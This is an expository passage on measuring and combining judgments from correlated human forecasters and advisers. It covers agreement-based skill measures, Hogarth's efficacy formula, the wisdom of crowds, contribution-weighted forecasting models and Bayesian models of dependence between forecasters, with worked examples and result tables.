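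Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, compared the CWS index with closeness to the group's average response as measures of performance on tasks with known answers. They gave 20 students addition and multiplication problems to solve in their heads, and had 12 experienced golfers putt towards a target from nine positions. They ranked the participants by each measure and by accuracy. The CWS ranking correlated with the accuracy ranking at 0.46 in arithmetic and 0.68 in golf, while the ranking by closeness to the group correlated with it at 0.70 and 0.89.

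Agreement therefore did better than the index Weiss had helped design as an alternative. The samples were small, and both tasks suited agreement. Students can do arithmetic and golfers can putt, so the group's average was a reasonable stand-in for the right answer. Weiss and colleagues make the same qualification. Their general objection to agreement is that people may agree on poor answers, which was unlikely in either task.

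Broomell and Budescu used their model to assess both positions without taking sides. They argued against Einhorn that experts need not weight cues similarly, since differences in weighting barely reduce agreement. Identifying the important cues matters more, and so does consistency, which both sides also require. Their objection to the CWS index was that a good judge should sometimes give different cases the same answer. For example, a patient with a high temperature but reassuring results on other tests might have the same overall risk as a patient with no fever. They also pointed out that the index does not measure whether the judgments are valid.

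The model supports Weiss and Shanteau's main point. The formula for the inter-judge correlation does not include the true outcome, so two doctors who average the same four worthless test results will correlate at 0.90, just as they would with four excellent ones. Skilled advisers can also fail to agree. If two advisers each rely on a different cue with a validity of 0.6, and the two cues are uncorrelated, their forecasts will be uncorrelated too, even though both forecasts are useful.

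Budescu's later work nonetheless used agreement between forecasters to measure skill. Forecasters' past accuracy is the best guide to their future accuracy, but it can take months or years for enough events to be decided. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, looked for a measure available sooner. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* scores forecasters by their similarity to their peers and shows that these scores can identify talented forecasters before any outcome is known.

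Comparing forecasters with a crowd can even work better than comparing them with what happened. A forecaster who rightly gives an event a 70% chance looks bad if it doesn't occur, but may still be close to the crowd's average. In a simulation in *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, the crowd was the more reliable standard under some conditions, and a study with 894 forecasters also supported scoring people this way. The method depends on the crowd's errors mostly canceling out. If most of the crowd follows the same misleading cue, forecasters who also follow it will get the highest scores.

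## What shared information means for pooling many forecasts

A decision maker whose advisers all use the same cues can look for another adviser or give the existing ones another cue. Broomell and Budescu compared these options, assuming the two cost about the same, by putting their model's inter-judge correlation into Hogarth's formula. In most cases, an extra adviser raised efficacy more than an extra cue.

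### An extra adviser or an extra cue

The gain from adding another adviser is often tiny. Suppose five advisers see five cues, the cues correlate at 0.5, and the advisers' rank-proportional weights also correlate at 0.5. With a noise-to-signal ratio of 1/9, the group's efficacy is 1.050. A sixth adviser raises it to 1.052. A sixth cue lowers it to 1.049, because it makes the advisers' judgments slightly more alike.

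The new cue could match the new adviser only if it lowered the average correlation between cues from 0.50 to 0.39. It would therefore have to correlate at only about 0.18 with each of the five old cues.

However, efficacy compares a group with its members, so it does not reflect improvements that all the members share. If all the cues have the same validity v, the original group's average forecast has a validity of 1.263v. Adding a sixth adviser raises this to 1.265v, while adding a sixth cue raises it to 1.282v. The cue improves accuracy about seven times as much as the adviser does, even though it lowers efficacy.

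Broomell and Budescu's baseball experiment allows a rough comparison between adding a participant and adding a statistic. In one group, four participants judged players from four highly correlated statistics. Efficacy was higher in a group with a fifth participant, and slightly higher still in a group of four with a fifth statistic. But the groups contained different people, and the group of five also saw a less correlated set of statistics, so its higher efficacy can't be attributed entirely to the extra participant.

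### Equal correlation, unequal accuracy

The example of two doctors with four test results shows more clearly why efficacy is a poor guide to accuracy. The test results again correlate at 0.5, each has validity v, and each doctor's noise-to-signal ratio is 1/9.

| Test results each doctor uses | Inter-judge correlation | Validity of one doctor | Efficacy | Validity of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
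| The same two | 0.90 | 1.10v | 1.03 | 1.12v |
| Two each, none in common | 0.60 | 1.10v | 1.12 | 1.22v |
| All four | 0.90 | 1.20v | 1.03 | 1.23v |

Two doctors who see the same two results agree exactly as much as two who both see all four, but their average is less accurate because they don't see the other two results. Dividing the four results between the doctors makes their average almost as accurate as giving both doctors all four. The small difference comes from noise, which in this model is slightly greater for a doctor who averages only two results.

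A low correlation is therefore useful when it comes from new information, but it can also come from carelessness. If both doctors use all four results and their noise-to-signal ratio rises from 1/9 to 1, their correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and their efficacy rises from 1.03 to 1.15, even though the validity of their average falls from 1.23v to 1.03v.

Broomell and Budescu recommend choosing advisers whose opinions are valid and as uncorrelated as possible, but they reject seeking out unreliable advisers just because they disagree. Whether advisers use different cues matters more than whether they disagree.

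They suggest choosing how many advisers to consult by setting a target for efficacy and finding the smallest group that reaches it. By Hogarth's formula, doubling the validity of a typical adviser takes six advisers if their forecasts correlate at 0.1 and 16 if they correlate at 0.2. If the correlation is 0.25 or higher, no number of advisers is enough. The target makes sense only for comparing groups whose members are about equally valid, for the reason the doctors illustrate.

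### What averaging two to six forecasts gains

How averaging improves forecasts also depends on what the advisers know. Ariely, Au and colleagues, including Budescu, tested predictions about two qualities of probability forecasts in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (2000). Diagnostic forecasts separate events that will happen from events that won't. Well-calibrated forecasts match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time.

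Suppose half of all events happen, and advisers with separate evidence give an average of 60% to those that will happen and 40% to those that won't. Individual forecasts may vary widely, but the average of a very large group will always be close to 60% or 40%. That average separates the events almost perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because nearly every event with an average near 60% happens.

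Suppose all the advisers have the same evidence, which justifies a forecast of 70%, and differ only through random error. Their average approaches 70% as more forecasts are included. It may be well calibrated, but it can't be more diagnostic than the shared evidence.

In two studies, Ariely and colleagues found that these predictions held up well even when conditions were not ideal. Averaging as few as two to six people's estimates brought substantial improvement. They concluded that a decision maker can anticipate the kind of improvement by considering what information the advisers have.

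Most panels have both shared and private information, and *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* points out that a simple average then gives too much weight to the shared part. Suppose five advisers each average the estimate in a common report with an estimate from a private source. All six sources are independent, and each typically misses by 10 points. The report makes up half of the group's average and each private source only a tenth, so the average typically misses by 5.5 points. Giving all six sources equal weight would reduce this to 4.1. Adding more advisers of the same kind can't bring the simple average's typical error below 5 points, because the report always makes up half of the average. The decision maker usually can't see the sources separately, so the paper proposes weighting the advisers' estimates using their predictions of their peers' estimates.

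### When a crowd is wise

Hogarth's formula measures accuracy by correlation, which ignores constant bias. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, used squared error instead, which includes bias. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a lower expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random. Some members can be more likely to be picked than others, for example those with better records.

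A simple average easily passes this test when every member is equally likely to be picked, because squared error penalizes large misses so heavily that the average can't do worse than its members do on average. It can fail when the random choice favors the best members. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that there is always a set of weights, chosen in advance, that passes. One such set weights each member by that member's chance of being picked.

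A crowd can be wise in this sense and still be inaccurate. If two advisers are both biased upwards by 10 points and have independent random errors of about 10 points, each typically misses by 14.1 points. Their average typically misses by 12.2. Davis-Stober and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a sports betting experiment by Simmons and colleagues (2011), who had manipulated the betting information to make people's predictions more biased. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it did better than individuals in every condition.

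Their analysis also shows that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. If two unbiased advisers each typically miss by 10 points, their average misses by 8.7 when their errors correlate at 0.5, by 7.1 when the errors are independent and by 5.0 when they correlate at −0.5. This benefit is mostly limited to small groups, because three or more people can't all err in opposite directions from one another. Among ten equally precise advisers, the average correlation between errors can't fall below −0.11.

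Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted average is almost always better than relying on the best member, unless the decision maker can identify that person with certainty. Like Hogarth, they find that a weaker adviser who differs from the group can be a better addition than a stronger one.

### Weighting forecasters by their contribution

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, turned this idea into a method for finding useful forecasters. It scores the crowd's average forecast for each past event on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 75. It then removes one forecaster and scores the average again. The forecaster's contribution is the score with them minus the score without them, averaged over all the events they forecast. For a new event, the method uses only forecasters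 with positive contributions and weights them in proportion to those contributions.

Suppose four forecasters give an event a 40% chance, a fifth gives it 80%, and it happens. The average forecast of 48% scores 73.0. Without the fifth forecaster, the average would be 40% and score 64.0, so that person contributes 9.0 points. Each of the others contributes −2.0. If all five had said 90%, each would have scored 99 but contributed nothing, because removing any one forecaster would leave the average unchanged.

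Budescu and Chen expected weighting forecasters by their contribution to the crowd's accuracy to work better than rewarding past accuracy, because forecasters' judgments are usually highly correlated. On many events nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly, so it is hard to tell from individual scores who knows more. A forecaster's contribution depends on the events where they depart from the crowd and turn out to be right.

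They tested the method on 104 current events from a public forecasting website, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten. For each event, they calculated the weights from the other 103. Contribution weighting scored an average of 88.3, compared with 83.7 for the simple average and 77.4 for weights that reflected past accuracy. Giving equal weight to the 220 people with positive contributions scored 86.5, so about 60% of the improvement over the simple average came from choosing whom to include.

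Some of the events used to set those weights ended after the event being predicted, so Budescu and Chen ran a stricter test on 90 new events, setting the weights using only events that had already been decided. Contribution weighting scored 87.9, compared with 83.6 for the simple average, and gave the better forecast for 71 of the 90 events. On the 16 economic events, contribution weighting did worse than the simple average, scoring 78.6 against 83.7.

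The European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters provided a test of the method on recognised experts. For inflation, the method scored 61.0 and the simple average 57.9, while giving every possible range the same probability would have scored 57.1. For economic growth, both methods did worse than this uninformed forecast. Weighting forecasters can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Contributions also carried over poorly between the two subjects, as 41% of the forecasters made a positive contribution in one but not the other.

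Smaller groups did even better on inflation. The top six contributors scored 62.6 with equal weights and 61.6 with contribution weights, and equal weights were better for any group smaller than 16. But groups of one or two did worse than the simple average of everyone. Six was the best size in hindsight, so a decision maker who had to choose the size in advance might gain less.

Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016), in *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, tested the method further in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Some forecasters worked alone and others in teams. Some received training in probabilistic reasoning, and in the second year some teams had professional coaches. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, give these average scores:

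| Forecasters | Simple average | Contribution weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 88.0 | 94.1 |
| Year 1, alone, trained | 90.6 | 96.6 |
| Year 1, teams, untrained | 90.8 | 95.2 |
| Year 1, teams, trained | 93.1 | 97.2 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Year 2, alone, trained | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Year 2, teams without coaches | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Year 2, teams with coaches | 95.1 | 95.7 |

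Contribution weighting beat the simple average in every condition, but by only about half a point for the second-year teams. Their simple averages were already above 95, which left little room for improvement. Teammates may also have shared what they knew, leaving less private knowledge for weighting to draw on. Weighting by past accuracy did much better here than on the website and came within about 0.1 points of contribution weighting for the teams without coaches.

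The method could also save money. In an analysis of trained individuals from the second year, the top 20 contributors, chosen after 25 practice questions, scored 95.3 at 57% lower cost. The method still performed strongly in simulations with dishonest forecasters.

### When equal weights are hard to beat

Contribution weighting never estimates the correlations between advisers directly. A decision maker who knew every adviser's bias, error variance and correlations with the others could calculate the best possible weights. But these usually have to be estimated from past forecasts, and small errors in the estimates can badly distort the weights, as with Clemen and Winkler's negative weights for economic models.

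Suppose one unbiased adviser typically misses by 10 points, another misses by 12, and their errors correlate at 0.85. The simple average typically misses by 10.6 points. The best weights put almost all the weight on the better adviser and reduce the typical miss to 10.0. However, a correlation estimated from 20 past forecasts could easily be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.94. An estimate of 0.94 leads to weights of 1.70 on the better adviser and −0.70 on the other, and the weighted forecast then typically misses by 10.8 points, slightly more than the simple average.

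In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman designed a statistical test for deciding when there are enough past forecasts to abandon equal weights. The test assumes that the simple average is better than a weighted one, finds the most plausible set of biases and correlations under which that would be true, and calculates how surprising the observed forecasts would be in that case. If they would be very surprising, the decision maker can use the weighted average.

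Huang and colleagues applied the test to eight or nine forecasters from the European Central Bank's survey. For inflation, about 32 past forecasts per person were enough to trust the estimated optimal weights, and contribution weighting needed fewer. For unemployment, the optimal weights needed about 48 and contribution weighting about 40. At one forecast a quarter, 32 forecasts take eight years to collect. They left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, when a common shock could have changed the size of the errors and the correlations between them, so less stable periods might require more data.

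A compromise is to estimate fewer correlations, since even ten advisers have 45 pairwise ones. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* (Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick, 2024) replaces the pairwise correlations with one common correlation but still allows for differences in skill. This heuristic outperformed other methods on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short track records. Equal weights are hardest to beat when records are short and advisers are similar in skill and highly correlated, because the possible gain is then small and the best weights are hard to estimate.

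### Recent models of dependence

Treating correlated advisers as independent can cause much larger errors than weighting them equally. If the prior odds of an event are even and ten advisers each put its probability at 70%, the naive Bayesian rule gives 99.98%.

Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, built a model that avoids this by giving each forecaster a skill level and each question a difficulty level. An easy question leads most people to the same confident answer, so the model attributes correlation between forecasters to the questions they share. On 180 questions answered by 85 people, its combined forecasts were more accurate than those of related Bayesian models. Models that assumed independence were overconfident.

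In *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025) model how experts' answers are correlated to decide whether to consult another expert. Their method is for classification tasks and combines a computer classifier's probabilities with the answers of experts already consulted. It uses the correlations to simulate what the remaining experts would probably say and estimate how useful it would be to ask one more.
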